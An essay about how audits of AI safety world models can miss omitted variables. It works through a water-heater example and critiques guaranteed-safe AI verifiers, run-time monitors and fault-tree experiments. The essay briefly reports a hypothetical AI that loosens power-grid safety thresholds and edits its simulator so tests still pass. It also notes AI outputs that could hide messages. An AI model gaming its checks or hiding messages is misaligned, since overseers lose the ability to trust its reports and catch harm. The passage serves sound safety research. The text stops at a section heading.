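# What Inspecting a Model Misses: Omitted Variables and Missing Mechanisms

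## Wrong assumptions and missing ones

A world model is an explicit description, usually mathematical, of how the relevant part of the world responds to an action. Engineers, economists and climate scientists use such models to predict what a design or a policy will do before anyone tries it. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence would base their guarantees on a world model. For example, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a program prove, relative to a world model, that an AI system's effects stay acceptable. Part of the appeal is that people can read the model and dispute it, but its most serious fault may be an omission, which readers can miss because they work from what is written.

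In current AI research, "world model" usually means a representation that a system learns from data. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that such models can predict well yet leave out the operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety limits that an engineer needs. An explicit world model is different because a person can inspect it line by line, and a small one fits in a sentence or two.

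### A tank and a thermostat

Take an electric water heater that holds 150 litres. Its simplest world model has one changing quantity, the water temperature T, and one equation:

C × dT/dt = P × u − k × (T − R)

On the left, C is the heat needed to warm the whole tank by one degree, and dT/dt is how fast the temperature changes. On the right, P is the heater's power, and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The last term is the heat that leaks into a room at temperature R, at a rate k for each degree of difference between the tank and the room. The rest of the model is a thermostat rule that turns the heater on when T falls to 55 °C and off when T reaches 60 °C. Tanks about this simple are a standard example in control theory. For instance, *A synchronous rendering of hybrid systems for designing Plant-on-a-Chip (PoC)* (2015) uses one whose only continuous variable is temperature,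 with a controller that keeps the water between 20 and 100 °C.

To prove anything about the tank, an engineer also needs a safety specification, which is a formal statement of acceptable outcomes written in the model's variables, such as "T stays between 20 and 90 °C". A verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model. In this case the check is simple. Suppose the water starts between 55 and 60 °C. The heater is off from 60 °C upward, and the water can't warm further with the heater off, so T never comes near 90 °C. At 55 °C the heater comes on and warms the water faster than the leak cools it, so T never falls to 20 °C. This proves that T stays within the specified range as long as the tank behaves as the equation describes.

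A model audit checks a model by reading its structure, assumptions and parameters. For the tank, an auditor would look up P on the heater's rating plate, calculate C from the volume of water, compare k with the insulation's data sheet and check the thermostat rule against the device on the wall. A good auditor would also ask whether the equation has the right form.

In a decision audit, people judge particular decisions without examining the equation, either before or after the effects are known. Suppose someone proposes turning a water heater's thermostat down from 60 to 49 °C to save electricity. A plumber or a doctor can approve the change or object beforehand. Afterwards, someone can read the electricity meter, take a shower, or measure the temperature of the water in the tank.

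### A wrong number and an absent one

Suppose the model gives the heater's power as 3 kilowatts when it is actually 4.5. Ignoring leaks, the equation then predicts that warming the water from 20 to 60 °C will take 140 minutes, but the tank takes 93. This is a wrong stated assumption, meaning a false assumption that the model states explicitly, so a reader can dispute it. Anyone with access to the heater's rating plate can quickly correct it.

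An omission is a variable, causal pathway, interaction or event that affects the outcome but appears nowhere in the model. Every model leaves out nearly everything, and leaving out something irrelevant, such as the colour of a tank, does no harm. Leaving out a time delay can. *Switching Controller Synthesis for Delay Hybrid Systems under Perturbations* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes a heated tank whose water should stay between 20 and 90 °C, and notes that the usual models neglect the lag in the pipes and the thermometer. With that lag, the water can pass limits that a proof without it seemed to guarantee. The overshoot is roughly the heating rate times the delay. The 150-litre tank warms by 0.43 degrees a minute, so a three-minute delay carries it 1.3 degrees past the temperature at which the heater is meant to switch off. That is harmless if the cut-off is 60 °C, but a cut-off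 of 89 °C would let the water exceed the 90 °C limit.

Whether a gap counts as a wrong assumption or a missing one also depends on what the modeller writes down. Had the modeller written "we assume that the heater responds at once", the same gap would be a stated assumption, and a reader could object to it. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, describes a tool for stating such assumptions, the model boundary chart, which lists the variables that a model computes, those that it takes as given and, "as best we can", those that it excludes. Exclusions that the modeller forgets will not appear on the chart. To guard against unlisted omissions, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a July 2026 post that updates a framework of principles for AI oversight, calls for systems to behave safely when they meet conditions that their learned environment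 "omitted, simplified or represented incorrectly".

### Four kinds of omission

**A missing variable.** The equation above omits the water level. The heated hold-up tank, a well-known test case in reliability engineering, also began with a variable missing. Two pumps let liquid into the tank, a valve lets it out and a heat source warms it. *Predictive maintenance for the heated hold-up tank* (de Saporta and Zhang, 2012) recounts that the first version tracked only the liquid level and that later papers introduced the temperature. A model with level alone can represent the tank running dry or overflowing, but not overheating, which the later versions also count as a failure. Neither quantity can substitute for the other. With no liquid coming in, the later equations give a temperature rise of 3.4 degrees an hour at a level of 7 metres and 6.0 degrees an hour at 4 metres, because the same heat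 goes into less liquid.

A model with a single T for the whole tank treats the water as well mixed, so it leaves out a mechanism, the process of layering. In a real household tank, cold water enters at the bottom while hot water leaves at the top, and the layers stay separate. Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, report that researchers on advanced control often use one-temperature models even though manufacturers design tanks to encourage layering. Their own model divides the tank in two. The water at the bottom can be much cooler than the temperature setting. Roman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Water Heater Type, Temperature Setting, Operational Conditions, and Insulation Affect Ecological Niches*, set both heating elements of a 151-litre tank to 66 °C and found that after 45 hours the water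 at the bottom was at 43.2 °C. Repairing the model here means adding a second temperature, so a missing mechanism may well bring a missing variable with it.

A model can include all the right quantities and still omit an interaction or feedback between them. In the hold-up tank benchmark, the pumps and the valve fail more often as the liquid gets hotter, by a factor of 80 at 100 °C compared with 20 °C. One pump's mean time to failure drops from 438 hours at 20 °C to about five and a half hours at 100 °C. If the pumps stick shut, no cool liquid arrives, the temperature rises, and the parts that still work become more likely to fail, which can remove the last means of cooling. A model with fixed failure rates would include the same pumps, valve, level and temperature but miss this feedback. The benchmark's designers chose the factor of 80 to make the dependence strong, so it illustrates the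 problem and does not measure any real pump. The classical versions of the benchmark also omit failures of the control unit, which De Saporta and Zhang added. In their version, the unit works with probability 0.8 each time the tank needs it and never recovers after a failure, so it has about one chance in three of surviving five calls.

**The model has no variable for one harm, the growth of *Legionella*.** This bacterium causes Legionnaires' disease and grows fastest between 38 and 47 °C. Roman and colleagues estimated that about 13 litres at the bottom of the tank at 66 °C were in that range. They inferred the danger from temperature alone, because years of attempts to establish the bacterium in their test rig had failed. In *Vertical stratification of the water microbiome in an electric water heater tank* (2024), Gomez-Alvarez, Ryu and colleagues tested for the bacterium in a single tank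 that they sampled twice. With the thermostat at about 49 °C, the water at the bottom was below 35 °C, and *Legionella pneumophila* was more concentrated there than higher up.

The heat equation has no variable for bacteria. Since an engineer writes the specification in the model's variables, the specification cannot rule them out, and the verifier will pass the tank. A more accurate heat model does not fix this by itself. Roman and colleagues also tested a tank with a pump that recirculates and mixes the water. The one-temperature equation is nearly accurate for that tank, yet at a setting of 48 °C, about 150 litres of the mixed system sat in the most dangerous range, compared with 40 litres for the layered one.

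### The claim and the counterclaim

The argument against trusting model audits is that auditors check the symbols in the equations, but nothing there prompts them to look for something left out, such as a bacterium. An auditor who has confirmed P, C, k and the thermostat rule reasonably feels that the whole model is sound, although the audit covered only what the model includes. The audit can therefore leave people worse off than before, because the omissions remain and everyone has stopped looking for them. As Sterman writes, "The most important assumptions of a model are not in the equations". On this view, concrete decisions are different because their effects occur in the real world, where the missing variables are at work whether or not anyone thought of them.

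Reyes Premer and colleagues describe a study of 191 customers in a scheme to shift their water heaters' electricity use away from peak hours. The control standard, CTA-2045, follows the utility's schedule or signals and does not automatically account for when a household draws hot water. Around 40 per cent of the customers reported cold water, which they could notice without knowing any control theory, and two left the study.

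The claim that reading rarely finds omissions allows for exceptions. Sterman himself found an omission by reading the early-1990s version of DICE, an influential model of the climate and the economy by the economist William Nordhaus. In its equation for atmospheric carbon, 64 per cent of emissions enter the air and the other 36 per cent are unaccounted for. Carbon that later leaves the air also disappears from the model, which has no ocean or forest to hold it and eventually fill up. Sterman could see that a carbon store was missing because matter is conserved, but no comparable law requires a heat equation to include bacteria.

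Defenders of explicit models reply that nobody judges a decision without a model. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using one, with its assumptions hidden and its consistency untested, so the only choice is whether to write it down. The householder who approves the change from 60 to 49 °C relies on some picture of electricity bills and warm showers, which leaves out bacteria just as the equation does. But a microbiologist can read the equation and ask about bacteria, which isn't possible when the model is only in the householder's head. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument for AI: any safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes them explicit.

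Evidence suggests that people's mental models are poor, even for something as simple as a tank of water. Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney showed graduate students at MIT a graph of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw how much water the tub held over time. The outflow was constant and the inflow followed a simple pattern, yet only 36 per cent got it right, even under generous marking. Nothing was missing from the problem, so the result is weak evidence about omissions, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on unaided judgement.

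Waiting for the effects does not remove the difficulty, because someone has to decide which effects to look for and for how long. If a water heater's thermostat is turned down, a cold shower is obvious the same morning and the saving appears on the next bill, but an infection may come much later, in one person, and may never be connected with the tank. *Compromised Effectiveness of Thermal Inactivation of Legionella pneumophila in Water Heater Sediments* warns against turning heaters down or off to save energy without a risk analysis. It cites earlier findings of *L. pneumophila* in the sediment of 45 per cent of heaters set below 40 °C, compared with 14 per cent of those set higher. A decision audit that stopped at the electricity bill would have counted the change a success. Waiting also allows the harm to happen before anyone can learn from it, even when the harm is grave.

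Both sides agree that models leave things out. They disagree about whether an omission is easier to find by inspecting the model on paper or by looking at the results of a decision. Past omissions can provide evidence on this question.

### What to ask of each case

We can ask some of the same questions about any such history, whether it concerns a reactor or a driverless car. Who examined the model or the decision, and what did they know? A control engineer and a microbiologist will read the tank equation differently, so saying that "experts reviewed it" doesn't tell us enough. What did they miss, and was it an omission or a false statement that they accepted? What exposed the problem, such as a reader, a measurement or an accident? How long had people been relying on the model by then, and what financial losses, injuries or wasted effort did the delay cause?

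The remaining question is whether the other kind of audit would have found the omission sooner. It is the hardest to answer fairly, because once somebody has named an omission, it looks obvious and any audit seems bound to have caught it. Evidence from before the discovery is better, such as an objection someone had already raised or a measurement nobody had followed up. Such evidence exists for the layers in the tank. Manufacturers were designing for layering while control researchers modelled uniform water, so a model audit that included a tank designer could have found the gap without a probe. A microbiologist among the readers might have been enough to catch the omission of bacteria, but checking whether showers were satisfactory would not have caught it, however many were checked.

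## The guaranteed-safe AI proposal and its world model

Dalrymple and colleagues would put a world model between a powerful AI system and everything it can affect. The AI proposes an output, such as a plan or a control program, and a verifier uses the world model to work out whether the output's effects meet a safety specification. Only outputs that pass take effect. People need to understand the world model and the specification, because the guarantee is only as reliable as they are. They don't need to understand the AI, which may be an opaque neural network, or read the verifier's proof, which a few hundred lines of trusted code can check.

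The case for the proposal rests partly on the weakness of judging a system by its behaviour. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that explicit models make things safer, but weaker evidence that people can find omissions by reading a model, because the engineers who improved the theory could presumably learn from the many bridges that had collapsed.

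### The third condition

The paper's Definition 3.1 sets three conditions. The specification must express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a probability bound, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model must cover all "potential future effects" of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

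That last condition in effect bans leaving out anything that matters to the specification. The tank's equation may still omit the tank's colour, but whether an omission breaks the condition depends on how the specification is written. Suppose the specification requires the temperature T to stay between 20 and 90 °C. Omitting the pipe delay breaks the condition, because the delay changes T. Bacteria don't change T, so the equation can omit *Legionella* without breaking the condition, and the fault lies in the specification for not covering illness. If the specification required that the water make nobody ill, the same equation would fail because it omits *Legionella*.

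An appendix restates the definition in mathematics but omits the third condition. It defines a world model as any function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The tank's equation fits this definition with or without the delay. A guaranteed-safe system is then a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a world model, a specification and a verifier whose result falls in a permitted range. It is hard to see how the appendix could have kept the third condition. Whether a model covers every relevant effect depends on how it relates to the world, and checking that mathematically would require a second, fuller model for comparison.

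Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone succeeded in building it. Applied to the water heater, their six levels look like this:

| Level | World model | For the water heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design | A controller trained on temperature records |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | A neural network that predicts T |
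| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made models | A program that proposes heat equations and should give reasonable odds to the textbook one |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The heat equation, after engineers have checked every term |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The heat equation, with a proof that physics allows no temperature path outside it |
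| 5 | None; the guarantee holds in every possible world | The controller never sends an "on" signal when its reading is above 60 °C |

### What an auditor could confirm

Level 3 relies on a model audit. An auditor can check every term in the equation, but the third condition is a claim about all relevant effects. A single omitted effect, such as a pipe delay, would refute it. Reading the model can't confirm it, because the model contains only the effects its writer included. The auditor would need a separate list of effects to compare with the model. Physics supplies such a list in special cases, which is how Sterman could tell that carbon was missing from DICE. Accident records and experts from other fields can supply more. None of these lists is guaranteed to be complete, so an auditor can at most report where they looked and that they found nothing missing there.

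A formal proof exposes some hidden assumptions, since a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from a stated premise, but it won't expose the assumption that nothing else heats the water. The equation has no term for another heat source, so the proof that T stays below 90 °C never uses that assumption as a premise.

The auditor's job also gets harder as the subject gets more complicated. Engineers can write a model by hand when they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an AI that deals with people, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Machine learning would then have to produce the model, and the auditor would be reading equations that no human wrote, without a human modeler to ask what they had considered and left out.

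Moving up to Level 4 helps with missing influences on temperature, but physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a water heater contains *Legionella*. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells.

### An allowance for unknown heat

The first defence against omissions is overapproximation, using a model that allows at least every behaviour the real system can show. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, explains the idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that gives a temperature only as below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and a safety guarantee depends on accuracy. The same approach could handle people, who are too complicated to describe in a readable model. The model would list possible human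 behaviours without probabilities, and the verifier would have to prove that the specification holds for every one.

For the tank, an engineer can add a disturbance d to the equation:

C × dT/dt = P × u − k × (T − R) + d

Here d is an unexplained flow of heat, which may vary in any way within a stated range. Suppose the tank loses 2 watts for each degree it is above the room temperature of 20 °C, so that it loses 140 watts at 90 °C. If d never exceeds 130 watts, the heat loss exceeds d before the water reaches 90 °C, and the proof still holds. Unlike a model audit, the proof covers any source of heat within that range, such as sunlight on the casing or a warm pipe next to the tank, even if nobody thought of it.

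But the allowance has to be large enough. A forgotten solar heating coil that adds 1,000 watts would take the water from 60 to 90 °C in about six hours. The equation also has no term for anyone using the hot water. When the tank is at 55 °C and refills with water at 10 °C, a tap running at 8 litres a minute removes heat at about 25 kilowatts. If the engineer allows for a heat loss that big at all times, the verifier can no longer prove that the tank stays above 20 °C. To get a useful proof, the engineer has to describe when and how people use hot water, and that description can also leave things out.

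Allowing for a larger disturbance d does not help with the bacteria. Because d is in watts, it can only change the temperature T, and a verifier that considers every possible T still cannot check for infection, which the model leaves out. Overapproximation widens the range of the variables in a model, but someone has to add the missing ones. Once a person has named *Legionella*, a cautious rule is easy to write, such as keeping all the water well above the temperatures at which it grows.

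In an example from biology, Ammann proposes guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pairing could let the virus in. The test is conservative, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The test is possible because biologists already know that a virus has to enter a cell to infect it. A virus that destroyed wheat could pass, because the specification covers only human infection.

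### Where ε would come from

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to account for uncertainty about the model. In their simplest illustration, a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The model is then right at every step with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When it is, the proof applies, so the real system meets the specification with at least that probability.

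With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is only about 0.37. If each step is a minute, 1,000 steps is less than 17 hours of running a water heater. For a bound of 99 per cent over a year, ε would have to be about two in a hundred million, which allows the model to be wrong for one minute in about a century. To show this from experience with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need about 300 years of records without any errors by the model. A manufacturer could collect them in a year from 300 tanks, but the records would cover only what the tanks' sensors measure, and temperature readings would not show whether the water contained bacteria.

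A single rate per step also describes omissions badly, because an omission is there from the start. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something missing makes the model wrong at the first step. Then ε must be at least 0.05, however short the proof's horizon. Over 100 steps the bound falls below 1 per cent, although the true probability may stay close to 95 per cent, because a model that is correct at the first step may well be correct at the rest. The bound remains valid, but its value depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent. That number is the completeness uncertainty, the part of a risk estimate's uncertainty that comes from what the analysis left out. An auditor cannot derive it from the equation. The best available evidence would be how often similar models have turned out to be missing something.

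Dalrymple and colleagues suggest spreading probability over many candidate models and updating it as data arrive. This works well if one of the candidates is right. But if none contains bacteria, temperature readings will only move probability from one bacteria-free model to another. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that calibration (matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies) can't by itself resolve uncertainty from missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong structure.

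### Short horizons and run-time monitors

Shorter horizons raise the bound. With ε = 0.001, the bound over ten steps is 0.99. Dalrymple and colleagues propose letting an AI run for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. In a version Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system while a simple one stands by. The verifier only has to prove that, over the next couple of steps, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety.

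The proposal's best answer to omissions is a run-time monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. Suppose the tank with the forgotten solar coil is at 60 °C with its heater off. The equation predicts that the water will cool by about half a degree in the next hour, but it warms by about five. A monitor with a thermometer would catch the discrepancy with hours to spare, even though nobody had thought of solar coils, because it checks the model against the real tank.

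The fallback still has to work against a cause that nobody has identified. Cutting the heater's power is the obvious choice, but it would not counteract the coil, whereas letting in cold water would. If the cause is bacteria, cutting the power would make the problem worse. When nobody draws water, the tank cools slowly and spends about 35 hours between 47 and 38 °C, where *Legionella* grows fastest. The thermometer readings match the equation as the tank cools. Short horizons don't help either, because every period passes its check while the bacteria multiply from one period to the next. Someone also has to take the alarm seriously, which did not happen at first with anomalous readings of Antarctic ozone.

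Recent reviews reach similar conclusions about models that AI systems learn from data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on 163 works and warn that a plan can show no violations in the model and still be unsafe "if the model omits the relevant event". They recommend several layers of defence because no stage of a system can detect all its own blind spots. They found few studies that trace a model's error through to its consequences, so there is little evidence on how much harm such omissions cause in practice. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* proposes that a system check whether current evidence supports the model's premises, and gather more data, defer or abstain when it doesn't. This check covers only premises that someone has identified.

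### Why search makes omissions worse

A thermostat does harm through an omission in its model only by chance, but an AI that searches for the best plan can be led to a harmful one by the search itself. Suppose someone asks an AI to minimise the tank's electricity use while meeting the temperature specification and keeping the water at 40 °C or more for showers. The tank loses heat at 80 watts when kept at 60 °C and 42 watts at 41 °C, so the AI chooses 41 °C, which puts the whole tank in the range where *Legionella* grows fastest. The model includes the electricity that extra heat uses but not its effect on bacteria, so the search treats the extra heat as waste. A plumber who left the dial at 60 °C out of habit would have avoided much of the danger, even without knowing the reason for that setting.

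*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal account of planners that exploit a model's errors. It notes that its definition is all-or-nothing, and that small, rare cases where a model ranks two options in the wrong order are unlikely to matter for safety. The tank's model makes a large error of this kind by ranking 41 °C above 60 °C.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about objectives. A person wants more of each of L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps improving its score as far as it can.

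Their first theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and score higher. The minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's wellbeing falls below any given level. The minimum for an unmentioned attribute must be low enough, and the feasible states above any given level of wellbeing must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the minimum is low enough, compactness is necessary and sufficient for the result to hold whichever incomplete objective the person chooses.

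In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Its objective includes only the first two, and one of the omitted attributes, wellbeing, is the hardest of the four to measure. True value rises at first, so anyone judging the system by its early results would have approved it, but value then levels off and falls. They report that true value ends below zero whichever two attributes the company includes.

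The theorem is about objectives and assumes a robot that never stops optimising, so it may not fully apply to a verified AI. Dalrymple and colleagues, who cite the theorem, require a specification that a plan can satisfy completely, in order to relieve the pressure to keep optimising. A check that only passes or fails plans does not push the tank towards 41 °C. But people also want their hot water to be cheap, and asking the AI to save electricity brings the pressure back. The 2020 meta-review of the theorem's paper from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, records reviewers' doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

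Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, although they admit that the set is presumably large and unknown. Or the person could revise the objective at regular intervals. If the robot wastes nothing and the objective contains the attributes that matter most at the time, small improvements in the score are real improvements. This result doesn't clearly support decision audits, because the person in their model observes every attribute of the world before each revision, unlike the householder with the water heater.

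*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of bits about the designer's preferences that a fixed objective that scores outcomes must carry to avoid catastrophe. The bound is proportional to 1/p, where p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If p is one in a million, the bound is a million times higher than if p were one. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from the agent's competence. The paper gives the example of an AI that maintains a power grid's software and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could rule out this trick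 after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about any other. Real preferences have more structure, so the size of the bound is doubtful even if the direction is right. Marklund and colleagues also show that a suitably limited agent can do better than no agent at all. The tank is an example, since an AI allowed to choose only between 58 and 62 °C would save a little electricity and never reach 41 °C.

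Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it must be possible to model the world accurately enough, because an AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a planner needs accurate predictions only about things that affect its plan. The AI that saves electricity can succeed completely without representing bacteria. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish the information a model needs for its task from the information it needs for safety.

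### The dispute over guarantees

Ammann's post answers two main critics. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any proof will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that a verifier would need impossibly detailed data about the world's starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed but none about the landing.

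Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model. She replies that exact starting conditions matter only for exact predictions, and that a proof that some quantity stays below a limit can start from a range of conditions. This holds for the tank, where the proof works for any starting temperature between 55 and 60 °C. But it doesn't address the worry about omissions, because allowing a range of starting temperatures doesn't account for what else is in the water.

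Her broader reply, which repeats a point from the original paper, is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions and guaranteed-safe AI makes them explicit. This reply is strong when a stated assumption is wrong and weaker when something has been omitted. The third condition of Definition 3.1 does include the assumption that nothing else matters, but a reader who doubts it can't tell from it where to look for what is missing. Still, people who rely on testing also assume, often without saying so, that they have measured everything that matters, and critics of guaranteed-safe AI need to show that their alternative finds more omissions.

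Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* Ammann also answers, replied in the comments. He had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted. He called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". His complaint about the word "guarantee" is fair, but the design still needs monitoring, because the proof shows that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. He was harsher about overapproximation, calling it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce models that are both sound and tight enough to prove something useful. The tank shows that this is possible for a simple device. It is still unclear whether it is possible for the systems that worry AI researchers, and Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project to settle the question.

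He also complains that advocates defend the method's feasibility by citing closed, well-understood domains, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann does limit the scope, considering the method a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains but a poor one for chatbots, because natural language is too open for safety to be specified formally. This limit leaves less for the world model to omit, but it also excludes much of what people use AI for.

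One of Ammann's suggestions tries to limit an effect without modelling it. An AI might hide a harmful message to its users inside a correct answer, so she would accept an answer only with a proof that it is both correct and the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, so no model of human psychology is needed. A commenter pointed out that this defence leaves out the time or energy an AI takes to answer, which could also carry information.

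### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives an explanation from November 2025 by David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, of why its plans had changed. The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but it cancelled the competition because general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The money would instead fund a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, and his leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

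By May 2026 Ammann was the director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann puts the sum moved at £18 million and describes a second change. The programme had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement is less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Software is easier to model than a water heater because its designers decide most of what can happen in it, although faults can still come from outside the code they have proved correct.

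A proof's trusted base is everything it takes for granted. In the thesis, Ammann expects this base to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the proving. People will need to audit these with particular care. She therefore wants tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and others that help experts put into words what they know but have never written down. The thesis reports no trial of whether such tools find omissions.

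The tank's model doesn't include bacteria, so a tool that searches only that model for counterexamples will never find one. The tool could still describe what the model permits, such as a plan that passes the check while holding the water at 41 °C for a year. A microbiologist who accepted the heat equation might well object to that plan. Ammann's earlier post proposes a similar tool, an AI assistant that picks out implications likely to surprise the people building the model. An assistant trained on the medical literature might even name *Legionella*. Neither approach would help much with a hazard that nobody has discovered yet.

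The thesis suggests that the goal of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency" for models of epidemics, ecosystems and the climate, where causes are uncertain. A consistency check can find two parts of a model that contradict each other. The tank's heat equation omits bacteria but would still pass, because nothing in the equation contradicts that omission.

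## Experiments on whether inspectors notice what is missing

If a consistency check can't find an omission, someone reading the model has to notice it. Hindsight makes past accidents a poor guide to how well readers do this. Experimenters avoid that problem by removing part of a fuller description and asking people to judge what is left. They know in advance what is missing, and they can compare these readers with others who saw the fuller version.

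### A car that won't start

The best-known experiment of this kind used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers draw such trees to estimate risks such as that of a reactor accident. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper) used a more familiar failure, a car that doesn't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the experiment's instructions and main figures.

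The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh was labelled "all other problems". Readers had to think of 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimate how many of the delays each branch caused, with the estimates adding up to 100. According to the instructions, the seventh branch was there because the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

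Ninety-three people, described as ordinary subjects, saw the full tree. Another 29 people, all college students, saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 other students saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The students got the same instructions, except that theirs mentioned three named categories instead of six.

People who saw the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5 delays in 100, the ignition for 14.4 and mischief for 5.1, and put 7.8 under "all other problems". The first pruned tree left out the three named causes, so students who saw it and kept those causes in mind would have put the sum of all four figures, 46.8, under "all other problems". They put 14.0. This was 6.2 points higher than the full-tree group's figure, about 16 per cent of the 39.0-point increase needed.

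The table shows the same calculation for the second pruned tree and for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned tree.

| Readers | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | Consistent figure | Adjustment made | Figure if nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 16% | 12.8 |
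| Students, second pruned tree | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 28% | 16.7 |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 41% | 9.7 |

Even a reader who noticed nothing missing would have to make the numbers add up to 100, and the last column allows for this. The simplest way to reach 100 is to scale up the remaining branches. On the first pruned tree, that would give 43.2 for the battery, 31.6 for the fuel system, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for everything else. The students' averages were 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0, almost exactly what they would be if the three missing branches had never existed.

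Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, since 21.5 is well above the 9.7 that scaling up would produce. Experience may have helped, although with groups of 13 and 16 some of the difference could be chance. Even so, the mechanics made less than half of the adjustment implied by their colleagues' answers. Engineers have made similar oversights in their own designs. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

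The experiment compared the groups' estimates with each other, not with counts of real breakdowns, so the people with the full tree may have been the ones who were wrong. When Fischhoff and colleagues presented the same set of problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30 per cent more failures to it. Listing a cause separately seems to inflate its estimate, so part of the 46.8 may be inflation too. The task also required only numbers, so a student who put 14.0 under "all other problems" might still have mentioned the ignition if asked what was missing.

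A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates of the total risk of a starting failure than people who saw the full tree. This second finding matters more for safety because it shows the overconfidence that critics of model audits worry about.

The amount of detail made little difference. People judged a branch about as troublesome when the tree merely mentioned it as when it was fully drawn. This is encouraging for tools such as Sterman's model boundary chart, because naming an excluded cause in a single line may give much of the benefit of modelling it, although somebody has to think of the cause first.

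### Why readers overlook the missing branches

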